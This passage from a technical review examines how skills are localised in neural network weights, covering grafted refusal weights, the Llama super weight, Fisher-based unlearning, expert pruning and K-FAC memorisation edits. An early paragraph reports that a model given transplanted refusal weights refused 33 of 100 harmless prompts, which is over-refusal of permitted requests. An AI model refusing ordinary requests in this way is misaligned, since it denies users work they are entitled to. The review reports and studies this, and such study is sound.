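| Blocks copied | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals out of 100 | 13 | 29 | 42 | 52 | 54 | 64 | 61 |

Six blocks thus led to slightly more refusals than all seven. In the other pair of models, based on Llama, the interactions had the opposite effect. When Zong and colleagues copied the eight blocks separately, they got three refusals in total on one set of 30 prompts, but copying the blocks together produced 21. Ranking the blocks by their individual effects would have missed most of the combined effect.

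The transplanted weights also led to refusals of harmless requests. In the larger test, the RealSafe model with all the feed-forward weights refused 33 of 100 such prompts. Zong and colleagues had chosen these prompts to reveal excessive refusal, so the rate on ordinary requests would probably be lower. The experiments show that transplanting the feed-forward weights can transfer much of the trained model's refusal behaviour to the base model, but they give only weak evidence that this behaviour is located in layers 8 to 11.

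### Sufficiency without uniqueness

A sufficient region shows that some set of changes of its size can give the pre-trained model a skill. If grafting 8,500 fine-tuned values is enough, the pre-trained network must already contain everything else the skill requires. This is useful for storing or merging models. It is also a discovery about fine-tuning, since one might have expected a skill to need changes throughout the network.

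The fine-tuned model may not rely on the region, however. In the earlier six-parameter network, either of the two spelling parameters was sufficient, so neither was necessary. A search for the smallest sufficient region would return only one of them, and might return the same one every time if it always started from the same base mask. Panigrahi and colleagues report that regions learned from different training samples for the same task overlap heavily. This shows that their search is stable, but it could still miss other sets of parameters that would work.

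The search could also create some of the skill it appears to find. Learning a mask is a form of training, because it uses labelled examples to choose among millions of possible changes. Sung and colleagues describe earlier work that adapted a pre-trained model to a task only by learning which of its weights to zero. A learned mask might similarly combine fine-tuning changes to solve the task differently from the fine-tuned model. Grafted and fine-tuned models agree on about 95 per cent of examples in single-sentence tasks, which counts somewhat against this, but two accurate classifiers will agree on most examples however they work.

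A researcher could test this possibility by shuffling the fine-tuning changes within each weight matrix before learning the mask. If the search still found a region that worked, much of the skill would be coming from the mask. To test whether the learned region is necessary, the researcher could reset its weights to their pre-trained values in the fine-tuned model and measure how much performance drops. A second search that excludes this region would then show whether another set of weights can produce the same skill.

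## Separating task-specific from general importance

A Fisher ranking computed on arithmetic problems measures how strongly each parameter affects the model's answers to those problems, but not whether it affects arithmetic more than other tasks. A parameter that the model needs for processing any text can score high on arithmetic, French and film reviews, so the same general-purpose parameters tend to appear at the top of every ranking. To find parameters specific to one task, researchers compare scores across datasets, then check whether removing the selected parameters harms that task more than others.

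### The super weight

The machinery that tasks share can be as small as a single weight. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight in an early layer of Llama-7B, which they call a super weight, to zero, and the model could no longer write coherent text. For comparison, they zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than the super weight.

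The table gives average accuracy on seven tests and perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 6 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 5.7 |
| Super weight zeroed | 35.1 | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other weights zeroed | 69.2 | 6.1 |
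| Super weight zeroed, its large activation restored | 50.1 | 721 |

The super weight multiplies an input that is already large, which produces an exceptionally large activation. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, carry this activation through all the later layers. Its size and position are the same for every prompt. Without the super weight, the model gives too much probability to common function words and punctuation. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4 per cent, while the damaged model's most probable word was "the", at 9.0 per cent. Restoring the activation recovered only about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways.

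A researcher who tested only a few tasks could mistake this weight for a specialised one. Zeroing it reduced accuracy from 73.5 to 0.5 per cent on LAMBADA, where the model supplies the last word of a passage, but only from 78.7 to 59.9 per cent on PIQA, where it chooses between two answers. Guessing gives 50 per cent on PIQA, so the smaller drop still removed about two thirds of the model's advantage over guessing.

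The deletion does not prove that the super weight has a high Fisher value. Its large input tends to increase its gradient, but Yu and colleagues found that moderately enlarging the weight slightly improved accuracy. The loss may therefore be fairly flat around the trained value. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed that super weights are critical in two OLMo models, but found that large magnitude alone does not identify them and that the effect may not occur in every modern model.

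### Differences and ratios

A contrastive score compares a parameter's importance on target data with its importance on reference data. If $F_i^T$ and $F_i^R$ are the Fisher values of parameter $i$ on the two datasets, the simplest contrastive scores are the difference and the ratio:

$$d_i=F_i^T-F_i^R,\qquad r_i=\frac{F_i^T}{F_i^R}.$$

These can rank parameters in opposite orders, as three hypothetical weights show:

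| Weight | Reference value | Target value | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 25 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 3 | 1.6 |
| C | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-10}$ | about $10^{-10}$ | 100 |

Weight B has the highest raw score and the largest difference, but it matters almost as much to the reference data. The ratio ranks A above B, which is usually what a researcher looking for specificity wants, but it ranks C first even though C barely affects either dataset. Adding a small constant to the denominator, or requiring a minimum target value, keeps such weights from dominating the ranking. Rescaling a unit changes the difference but not the ratio.

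Neither score removes the effect of the model's confidence. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 on the reference data but only 0.9 on the target data, the ratio could be about 9 for every parameter, even if none is specialised. Comparing each parameter's rank on the two datasets removes this common factor, but not differences in confidence that affect some parameters more than others.

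A contrastive score also excludes parts that the target task needs. In the six-parameter network, a contrast between addition and multiplication would leave out the digit reader, which both tasks need. So the selected parameters may be specific to addition, but we can't expect them to be enough to perform it.

### Selective Synaptic Dampening

Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, used a ratio to make a trained network forget part of its training data. They start from the observation that zeroing every parameter with a positive Fisher value on the unwanted data would destroy the whole network, because most parameters would qualify. Their method, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), has three steps:

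1. Compute the diagonal Fisher values on the full training data, $F_i^D$, and on the data to be forgotten, $F_i^f$.
2. Select parameter $i$ if $F_i^f>\alpha F_i^D$, where $\alpha$ is a chosen threshold.
3. Multiply each selected parameter by $\beta_i=\min(\lambda F_i^D/F_i^f,\,1)$, where $\lambda$ controls how strongly the method shrinks it.

With a threshold of 10, weight A in the table qualifies for shrinking because its ratio is 25. If $\lambda$ is 1, the method multiplies the weight by 0.04, so a value of 1.5 becomes 0.06. Weight B has a ratio of 1.6 and keeps its value, although its raw score is higher than A's. Because the amount of shrinking depends on the ratio, a parameter far above the threshold shrinks more than one that barely passes it.

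The reference here is the full training data, which includes the data to be forgotten. Foster and colleagues chose it so that they could compute the reference values once and then discard the training data. They argue that the unwanted data are usually too small a share of the total to change the values much. But when the share is larger, it limits the ratio. If the unwanted data make up a share $\pi$ of the examples and $F_i^r$ is the Fisher value on the rest, then

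$$F_i^D=\pi F_i^f+(1-\pi)F_i^r\ \ge\ \pi F_i^f,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{F_i^f}{F_i^D}\le\frac1\pi .$$

The same threshold $\alpha$ can mean different degrees of specialisation in different experiments, depending on how common the class is. For one of ten equally common classes, the ratio cannot exceed 10, so a threshold of 10 selects no parameters, however specialised they are. For one class in twenty, a threshold of 10 against the full data is equivalent to a threshold of 19 against the retained data, and for one class in a hundred, it is equivalent to a threshold of 11.

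Foster and colleagues tested SSD on ResNet18 and Vision Transformer image classifiers, making them forget whole classes, a subclass such as rockets within vehicles, or 100 random images. They measured accuracy on the forgotten and retained data, and used a membership inference attack, which tries to tell from a network's outputs whether an image was in its training data. They report that SSD was competitive with methods that retrain the network. An earlier Fisher-based method, which adds noise to all the weights, performed worse and took 50 to 250 times as long. In a test on the rocket subclass, computing the reference values in advance cut SSD's computing time by about 84 per cent.

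Because SSD does not retrain the network, its results are more direct evidence about localisation than those of methods that retrain to repair damage from forgetting. However, average accuracy on the retained data can hide damage to related classes. If a network has 100 equally common classes and forgets one, completely losing another would reduce accuracy on the retained data by only about 1 percentage point.

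*Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) reports that existing methods for forgetting a class often damage that class no more than they damage other classes. Some leave information about the class in the network's internal representations and mainly shift the biases of its final layer. A fall in accuracy is therefore not enough to show that SSD removes the stored information. Models in which the location of the information is already known offer a stricter test.

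*Loss-Free Machine Unlearning* (2024) extends SSD to unlabeled data by replacing Fisher information with the gradient of the size of the output vector, the quantity that Memory Aware Synapses uses. The paper lists the need for labels as a drawback of Fisher information, but only the empirical Fisher needs them. The extended method still compares importance between datasets, which does not require Fisher information.

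### Double dissociation

Suppose zeroing a set of "arithmetic" parameters lowers a model's arithmetic accuracy by 70 points and its accuracy on factual questions by 9. This is a single dissociation, and general damage that affects every step equally can produce it if the arithmetic problems take more steps than the factual questions. A model that gets each step right with a probability of 0.99 solves about 82 per cent of twenty-step problems. If damage lowers that probability to 0.9, the model solves only about 12 per cent of them, while its accuracy on one-step questions falls from 99 to 90 per cent.

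A double dissociation needs a second set of parameters with the opposite effect. In the table, the damage from the arithmetic set is the same in both experiments, but only experiment 1 shows a double dissociation.

| Set zeroed | Arithmetic loss, experiment 1 | Factual loss, experiment 1 | Arithmetic loss, experiment 2 | Factual loss, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic set | 70 | 9 | 70 | 9 |
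| Factual set | 5 | 40 | 65 | 8 |

Experiment 1 rules out the explanation that arithmetic is simply more fragile, because the factual set does more damage to factual questions than to arithmetic. It does not prove that the two tasks are wholly separate, because they may still share parts that neither set includes. The two sets should also match in size, magnitude and layer, as random controls should.

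Making a network forget one class demonstrates only a single dissociation. To test for a double dissociation, a researcher would use SSD to make each of two copies of a network forget a different class, then measure both copies' accuracy on both classes.

### Twelve units in a mixture-of-experts model

In *Less is MoE*, He and colleagues tested whether raw empirical Fisher values could locate a capability in Qwen1.5-MoE. As described earlier, zeroing the 12 internal units with the highest scores on 128 grade-school mathematics problems almost eliminated the model's ability to solve such problems. They conclude that this "selectively destroys math reasoning" while mostly sparing factual knowledge. The full results are less tidy:

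| Test | What the model produces | Intact | 12 units zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | worked solution | 35.9 | 0.8 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | worked solution | 13.0 | 1.1 |
| HumanEval (coding) | program | 32.6 | 4.3 |
| MBPP (coding) | program | 24.6 | 17.0 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | short answer | 30.7 | 23.6 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | choice of answer | 59.3 | 53.4 |
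| C-Eval (knowledge, in Chinese) | choice of answer | 59.3 | 57.4 |
| CMMLU (knowledge, in Chinese) | choice of answer | 60.7 | 59.3 |

Subject matter and answer format vary together in this table. Mathematics problems require many correct tokens in a row, whereas a multiple-choice question may require only one. Performance on one of the coding tests also collapsed, which suggests that the damage affected long answers in general. However, the smaller loss on the other coding test shows that length does not fully explain the results.

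The model's outputs also suggest that it lost more than arithmetic. He and colleagues inspected all 1,319 answers to the mathematics test. The share with real reasoning fell from 60.0 to 4.2 per cent. About 31 per cent of the answers now copied the question in full, in part or in garbled form, and 7.5 per cent were empty. A model that had lost only arithmetic would more likely write coherent solutions with wrong sums.

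He and colleagues traced part of this failure to the attention sink, the tendency of language models to direct spare attention to the first token of a text. Zeroing the 12 units reduced attention to that token by about 70 per cent in the middle layers. They suggest that the sink stabilises long answers and matters less for multiple-choice questions. They did not run a control matched for both number of units and activation size, so they caution that removing other units with large activations might have the same effect.

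Like the super weight, the 12 units have unusually large activations, with averages from 7 to 450 times the median. This is partly because of how the score is calculated. The gradient for a unit's outgoing weight is the unit's activation multiplied by the gradient of the loss at that weight's output, so a large activation directly increases the Fisher value. The agreement between the two rankings is therefore not independent evidence that the units are important.

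He and colleagues also ranked the units on data for each of the eight tests and kept the top half for each. Any two of these halves shared between 53.6 and 69.6 per cent of their units, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Tests from the same domain overlapped most, with 65.3 per cent for the two mathematics tests, so the rankings contain some information about domains. But the overlap does not explain which abilities survived. The top half for grade-school mathematics shared 59.7 per cent of its units with MMLU's and 59.3 per cent with HumanEval's, yet the model kept most of its accuracy on MMLU but not on HumanEval.

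About 4.9 per cent of the units were in the top half for all eight tests, compared with 0.4 per cent expected by chance. Removing these units reduced accuracy to about 5 per cent on MMLU and almost zero on everything else. All 12 "mathematics" units were in this group. They could still have been much more important for mathematics than for the other tests, but only a contrastive score would show this. He and colleagues did not remove an equally small set chosen for knowledge questions and test whether the model could still do mathematics, so the experiment shows at most a single dissociation.

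*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) shows that removing a very small number of these models' subnetworks, called experts, made their output much worse in general and especially harmed mathematical reasoning. This is another reason for caution, because mathematics may be one of the first abilities to fail when a model loses parts that many abilities rely on.

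### Fisher information compared with other scores

He et al. provide better evidence that the empirical Fisher is useful for compression. They removed half of the experts from each layer, choosing them by one of four measures and keeping the data and procedure the same. On grade-school mathematics, the compressed model scored 18.0 when they used the Fisher, and 1.7 to 1.9 when they used weight magnitude, how often the model used each expert, or how much weight it gave the expert's output. On MMLU, however, the model scored 37.9 with the Fisher and 37.2 with the weight given to each expert's output.

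Removing half of the units inside every expert worked much better than removing whole experts and kept the mathematics score at 35.0. The ranking data seemed to matter here. The HumanEval score was 21.2 when He and colleagues ranked the units on coding data, but 5.5 when they used mathematics problems. This suggests that the mathematics ranking gave low scores to units that are important for coding, though differences in how they ran the two tests may explain part of the gap.

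He and colleagues compare the empirical Fisher with the diagonal Hessian only in theory, because computing the Hessian for this model would take several times as much computation. They also describe an experiment with a first-order score, the average absolute gradient, but report no results. They argue that this score and the empirical Fisher are the same up to a constant when weights are grouped into units, but this is not true in general. If one parameter has gradients of 1, 1, 1 and 1 on four examples and another has gradients of 0, 0, 0 and 3, the first has the higher average absolute gradient (1 versus 0.75), but the second has the higher empirical Fisher value (2.25 versus 1). The collapse caused by the 12 units therefore does not show that Fisher information locates critical units better than a first-order score would.

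### Lesions for three languages

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, used a first-order score and included an explicit contrast. They fine-tuned six language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters separately on English, Chinese and French books. For each language $L$, they scored parameter $i$ as

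$$I_L(\theta_i)=|\theta_i|\sum_t\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal L_L}{\partial\theta_i^{(t)}}\right| ,$$

where the sum runs over the training steps. This is the linear pruning score with the gradient's absolute value added up over the course of fine-tuning.

They then defined a core region, containing the parameters with the highest sum of the three scores, and a region specific to each language. For the language-specific regions, they converted each score to a percentile and subtracted the higher of the other two languages' percentiles. A parameter at the 95th percentile for French, the 60th for English and the 40th for Chinese gets a French-specific score of 35 points. A parameter at the 99th, 98th and 97th percentiles gets only 1 point, although its raw French score is higher.

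In each case, they zeroed the top 1 per cent of parameters within every layer and component, so every layer lost the same share. They compared the core lesion with a random one.

Cui and colleagues measured how well the models could predict human brain activity. In a brain scanner, 112 native speakers of the three languages listened to *The Little Prince*, and the models processed the same text. The researchers fitted a linear model to predict each person's brain activity from a language model's final layer, then measured the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

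The core lesion reduced this correlation by 60.32 per cent on average, and random lesions did much less damage. In Qwen2.5-7B, the core lesion raised perplexity from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. A model that gave every token in Qwen's vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of about 150,000. The damaged model therefore assigned high probability to wrong tokens, which suggests that zeroing these weights introduced false signals as well as removing information. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the fall in brain prediction may partly reflect this general collapse, and propose comparing lesions that damage language modelling equally.

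The core region can also include parameters that matter to only one language, because its definition ranks parameters by the sum of their scores in the three languages. A parameter with scores of 100, 0 and 0 would rank above one with scores of 30 in each. Using the lowest score instead would ensure that a core parameter matters to every language.

The language-specific lesions did less damage and left the three languages separate in the model's final layer. In Mistral-8B, each lesion reduced brain prediction most for native speakers of the matching language. This result meets the comparative form of double dissociation for every pair of languages, and unlike the mathematics result, it cannot be due to one language being more fragile. But the separation was incomplete, because the English and French lesions affected speakers of both languages more than they affected Chinese speakers. The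 clearest contrast is therefore between Chinese and the two European languages.

The result concerns brain prediction rather than the model's ability to use each language. Measuring perplexity in each language after each lesion would test more directly where the languages lie in the parameters. The summary over all six models also hides the size of the effects, because Cui and colleagues rescaled each map of brain effects to run from 0 to 1 before comparing languages. Lesions with maximum effects of 3 and 12 would both have a maximum of 1 after this step.

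### Choosing the reference data

A contrastive score can only separate the target from whatever the reference data contain. Suppose the digit reader and the carrying parameter in the six-parameter network had the following Fisher values:

| Parameter | Addition | Multiplication | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit reader | 4 | 4 | 0.1 |
| Carrying | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With spelling as the reference, the digit reader's ratio is 40, so a threshold of 10 would select it as specific to addition. Its ratio drops to 1 when multiplication is the reference, while the carrying parameter's ratio is 100 in both cases. A claim that a parameter is specific to addition is therefore incomplete unless the reference data is specified.

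A broad reference such as general web text does not solve this problem if related tasks are rare in it. In a mixture of 95 per cent spelling and 5 per cent multiplication, the digit reader's average value is about 0.3 and its ratio is about 14, so the digit reader would again pass the threshold. Comparing the target with each reference task separately and using the smallest ratio would exclude the digit reader. Cui and colleagues' language-specific score similarly subtracts the higher of the other two percentiles instead of their average.

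Datasets can also differ in ways unrelated to the capability. Cui and colleagues' English data consisted of *Jane Eyre* and *Pride and Prejudice*, while the French data came from *L'Étranger* and *Les Misérables*. Their scores could therefore reflect an author's style, a period or a subject as well as a language. Translations of the same books would remove many of these differences. A second set of books in each language would show how much of the ranking depends on the particular texts.

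For a single fact, the closest references are other facts of the same kind. The progress report *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* describes training a model to forget that Paris is the capital of France. The model also forgot that Rome is the capital of Italy, about 75 per cent as strongly. A reference set of unrelated text might not have revealed this side effect, because few sentences in it would require recalling a capital city. Including other capitals in the reference set would help exclude parameters used for capitals in general, but it might leave very few parameters for the fact about France.

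## Curvature along weight directions instead of single parameters

The scores in the previous sections rate parameters one at a time, but a network may spread a mechanism over thousands of weights, none of which matters much by itself. The mechanism can still be compact if the weights matter only in a particular combination. Researchers look for such combinations by measuring curvature along directions in weight space, where a direction is a pattern of changes to many weights at once. In one experiment on a 7-billion-parameter language model, recitation, factual recall and arithmetic depended on directions with low curvature, which an importance score would normally rank last.

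### What an eigenvector of the curvature is

Suppose a network's output is the sum of 1,000 weights, each equal to 1, and the loss is $\tfrac12(\sum_i w_i-1000)^2$. Every diagonal entry of the Hessian is 1, so a diagonal score ranks all the weights equally. But the loss depends only on their sum, so changes that offset each other have no effect, and the loss curves only along the direction in which all the weights change by the same amount.

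This direction is an eigenvector of the Hessian $H$, which means a direction $v$ for which $Hv=\lambda v$. The eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the curvature along $v$. If $v$ has length 1, moving the parameters a distance $t$ along it from a minimum raises the loss by $\tfrac12\lambda t^2$. In the example, one eigenvector has an eigenvalue of 1,000 and the other 999 have eigenvalues of zero. The diagonal entries of $H$ also add up to 1,000, so the eigenvector basis concentrates all of the curvature in one direction.

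A Hessian for $n$ parameters has $n$ perpendicular eigenvectors. Any change to the parameters is therefore a sum of steps $c_k$ along them, and the predicted rise in loss is $\tfrac12\sum_k\lambda_kc_k^2$. This formula has no cross-terms, so the diagonal approximation is exact in the eigenvector basis if the loss is quadratic.

But an eigenvector need not correspond to a mechanism. If two mechanisms use perpendicular directions with the same curvature, every mixture of those directions is also an eigenvector, and the calculation may return two mixtures instead of the two original directions.

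### Building K-FAC from two small matrices

A weight matrix with 4,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 40 million weights, so its Fisher information matrix has $1.6\times10^{15}$ entries. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced K-FAC to make such matrices manageable during training by replacing each one with two smaller matrices. In this example, the two smaller matrices have 116 million entries in total.

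1. The layer multiplies its input activations $a$ by the weight matrix $W$ to give the outputs $s=Wa$.
2. Let $g_i$ be the slope of the log-probability with respect to output $s_i$. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to the weight $W_{ij}$ is $g_ia_j$.
3. The Fisher entry for the weights $W_{ij}$ and $W_{kl}$ is therefore the average of $g_ig_ka_ja_l$.
4. K-FAC replaces this average with the product of two averages, $\mathbb E[g_ig_k]\,\mathbb E[a_ja_l]$.

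In matrix form,

$$F_W\approx G\otimes A,\qquad G=\mathbb E[gg^\top],\qquad A=\mathbb E[aa^\top],$$

where $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. $A$ describes which inputs tend to be active together, and $G$ describes which outputs tend to affect the predictions together. The labels come from the model's own predictions, so this approximates the true Fisher.

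The fourth step would be exact if the activations and gradients were independent. Martens and Grosse call it a "major approximation" that is unlikely to become exact under realistic assumptions, but they found it fairly accurate in practice. The approximation can be badly wrong for a single weight. Suppose a weight's input is 2 on one example and 0 on another, while the gradient at its output is 0 on the first and 2 on the second. The weight's gradient is the product of the two, which is zero on both examples, so its Fisher value is zero. K-FAC instead multiplies the average squared input, 2, by the average squared output gradient, also 2, and gives the weight a value of 4. This could happen to a weight whose input is strongest on examples where the model is already confident.

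K-FAC usually ignores interactions between layers too, as *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) explains. If a mechanism spans two layers, K-FAC can therefore show its parts in each layer but not that they work together. Martens and Grosse found that the inverse of the Fisher matrix nearly separates by layer, but the matrix itself does not.

### Removing low-curvature components

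The eigenvectors of $G\otimes A$ are easy to find because each one combines an eigenvector $u_i$ of $G$ with an eigenvector $v_j$ of $A$. If their eigenvalues are $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$, the curvature along the combined direction is $\lambda_i\mu_j$. Written as a weight matrix, this direction is $u_iv_j^\top$, which adds the pattern $u_i$ to the output in proportion to how much of the pattern $v_j$ is in the input. The curvature is high if $v_j$ is common and strong in the inputs and the predictions are sensitive to $u_i$.

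The weight matrix is a weighted sum of these components:

$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^\top,\qquad C_{ij}=u_i^\top Wv_j .$$

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited networks by removing the components with the lowest curvature. They ranked the components by $\lambda_i\mu_j$, kept the highest-ranked ones until these made up a chosen share of the total curvature, and set the remaining coefficients $C_{ij}$ to zero.

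For example, let

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1.8\\1.8&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad G=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two inputs usually rise and fall together, so the eigenvectors of $A$ point along their sum and their difference, with eigenvalues of 3.8 and 0.2.

| Component | Coefficient | Curvature | Share of total curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of inputs to first output | 2.83 | 3.8 | 53% |
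| Sum of inputs to second output | 2.83 | 3.04 | 42% |
| Difference of inputs to first output | 1.41 | 0.2 | 3% |
| Difference of inputs to second output | −1.41 | 0.16 | 2% |

Keeping at least 60 per cent of the curvature means keeping the first two components, and the matrix becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

After this edit, the layer can no longer respond to the difference between its inputs, even though none of its weights is zero. A map of individual weights could not describe the edit.

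The ranking depends on the curvature but not on the size of the coefficient, so it is closer to raw Fisher information than to a saliency. The Optimal Brain Damage formula in this basis would be $\tfrac12\lambda_i\mu_jC_{ij}^2$. A component with curvature 1 and coefficient 3 would have a saliency of 4.5, and one with curvature 4 and coefficient 0.5 would have a saliency of 0.5. Merullo and colleagues' rule would remove the first component before the second, although the predicted damage from removing the first is nine times as large.

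Wang, Grosse and colleagues (2019) used the saliency formula in *EigenDamage*. In a small network trained on MNIST, they found that the Fisher matrix was much closer to diagonal in the K-FAC basis than in the original basis. By pruning components in the K-FAC basis instead of individual weights, they reduced a residual image classifier to a tenth of its size with negligible loss of accuracy.

The product $\lambda_i\mu_j$ is only an estimate, because it relies on the independence assumption. *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (2018) keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but measures the curvature along each component directly, as the average of $(u_i^\top g)^2(v_j^\top a)^2$. According to *Under the Influence* (2026), this correction, called EK-FAC, takes one extra pass over the data. EK-FAC gives the correct value of zero in the earlier two-example case. Merullo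 and colleagues used the uncorrected products, so some of their components may be in the wrong order.

### Recitation in OLMo-2

Merullo and colleagues studied OLMo-2, a language model whose training text is public. They estimated $A$ and $G$ from about 20 million tokens. They then collected 1,000 passages that the 7-billion-parameter version had memorised, meaning that it could reproduce the next 48 tokens exactly when given the first 64. They used half of the passages to choose the settings for the edit and the other half to test it. They also tested the edit on 512 historical quotations for which the model could supply the last eight tokens. They did not use these quotations to choose the settings.

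Before any edit, the two kinds of text already produced different activations at the input to one feed-forward layer. Memorised passages activated the bottom half of the eigenvectors 23 per cent more strongly than other text did, while other text activated the top tenth 26 per cent more strongly.

The edit kept 60 per cent of the curvature in two of the three feed-forward matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25. Merullo and colleagues compared it with two other methods. Balanced Subnet trains a mask over individual weights to raise the loss on known memorised passages while keeping it low on other text. Singular-value truncation, like the edit, splits a matrix into components, but it ranks them by their strength in the matrix and needs no data. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with recitation in per cent. The near-exact column includes recitations with up to a quarter of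 the tokens wrong.

| Edit | Exact recitation, test passages | Exact recitation, quotations | Near-exact recitation, quotations | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 19.0 |
| Balanced Subnet | 6.0 | 60.0 | 79.0 | 23.6 |
| K-FAC | 3.4 | 16.1 | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Singular-value truncation | 3.0 | 17.5 | 30.4 | 22.5 |

Balanced Subnet learned to suppress passages like those it had trained on, but the model could still recite most of the quotations. The K-FAC edit reduced recitation of both without training on either. It also made the model worse on ordinary text, so the components it removed had other uses. The rise in perplexity corresponds to an increase of about 0.18 in the average loss per token.

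Some of the memorised text was still recoverable. When Merullo and colleagues perturbed the positions of the prompts, the edited model's average exact match grew from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They do not claim that the edit fully removes memories.

They also trained an image classifier after giving 10 per cent of its training images random labels, which it could learn only by memorising them. The K-FAC edit reduced the share of these random labels that the network reproduced from 81.6 to 3.5 per cent. Its accuracy on the true labels of those images rose from 10.5 to 66.5 per cent, and on new images from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent. These gains are stronger evidence than the drop in reproduced labels alone, because they suggest that the network had a general way to recognise the images, which the memorised labels had overridden and which survived the edit.

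### Reasoning, recall and arithmetic after the edit

Merullo and colleagues then gave the edited 7-billion-parameter language model a range of other tasks. They report how much of the original accuracy it kept:

| Kind of task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the answer in a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Questions that require recall from memory | 74–86% |
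| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

The fairest comparison between recall and reading comes from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Accuracy fell from 78.0 to 64.8 per cent when the model had to answer from memory, but only from 76.0 to 72.0 per cent when it could read the relevant Wikipedia page. In mathematics, the edited model sometimes made mistakes only in the calculation. In one grade-school problem, it wrote the same reasoning as the original model, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

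These ranges come from only some of the tests, and the full results vary more. On a test of multi-step arithmetic, accuracy fell from 29.2 to 11.6 per cent, so the model kept only 40 per cent of its original score. It kept 88 per cent on a test of following directions, although that is a reasoning task. Accuracy on true-or-false logic expressions rose from 76.4 to 81.2 per cent, which gives the figure of 106 per cent.

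Differences in how fragile the tasks are could explain part of the contrast, since an exact recitation requires 48 correct tokens in a row. But they don't explain all of it, because the logic problems also required long worked answers and the model got better at them. Balanced Subnet raised perplexity slightly more than K-FAC did, yet it left accuracy on grade-school mathematics at 61.0 per cent, compared with 44.7 after the K-FAC edit and 67.5 originally. General damage of this size therefore does not have to harm arithmetic as much as the K-FAC edit did.

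The results therefore support a selective effect, but only as a single dissociation, because Merullo and colleagues did not find a second set of components whose removal harmed reasoning more than arithmetic. They also caution that low-curvature components might perform precise calculations instead of storing memorised sums.

### Sharp for one example, flat on average

Earlier studies of single examples found that the loss curves sharply on memorised examples. This seems to conflict with the finding that memorisation depends on low-curvature components. Merullo and colleagues explain that the loss on each memorised example curves sharply along a different direction, while general mechanisms use the same directions for many examples.

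Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 passages. Each passage has a curvature of 100 along its own private direction and a curvature of 1 along a direction that all the passages share. Averaged over the passages, each private direction has a curvature of 0.1 and the shared direction has a curvature of 1. The shared direction ranks ten times higher, although each passage is a hundred times more sensitive to its private one. If every component has a coefficient of 1, removing them raises the loss as follows:

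| Component removed | Rise in loss on one affected passage | Rise in average loss |
|---|---|---|
| One private component | 50 | 0.05 |
| The shared component | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All 1,000 private components | 50 | 50 |

Removing a component that only one passage uses ruins that passage but barely changes the average over all examples. Averaging over the examples that do not use this direction dilutes its high curvature. Merullo and colleagues write instead that such directions largely cancel in the average, but Fisher information is an average of squares, which cannot cancel because they are never negative.

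Their results on facts fit this account. After the edit, accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points, while accuracy on the rarest, such as a company's chief executive, fell by as much as 78 per cent. The frequency ranking came from the training data of an earlier OLMo model, so it is only approximate for this one.

Confidence could also lower the curvature, as in the earlier one-weight model, because a model usually predicts memorised text with near certainty. Computing $A$ and $G$ only on memorised passages would help separate the two explanations. The components that support recitation should rise in the ranking if rarity is the cause, but many of them should stay low if confidence is the cause.

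High average curvature shows that the model's predictions on the chosen data are sensitive to a component, but low average curvature doesn't show that the component is unimportant. The component may do nothing, but it may also be used by only a few inputs, or the model may be too confident for small changes to matter. A researcher who searched for high curvature on general text would therefore miss the components used for arithmetic.

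The qualification also matters for methods that treat low-curvature directions as safe to change. *CrispEdit* (2026) uses K-FAC to restrict edits of language models to such directions, so that new information does not damage existing abilities. If the curvature is measured on general text, those directions may include the ones that support rare facts. Edits could then damage those facts, and tests of common abilities could miss it.

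### How much of the result depends on curvature

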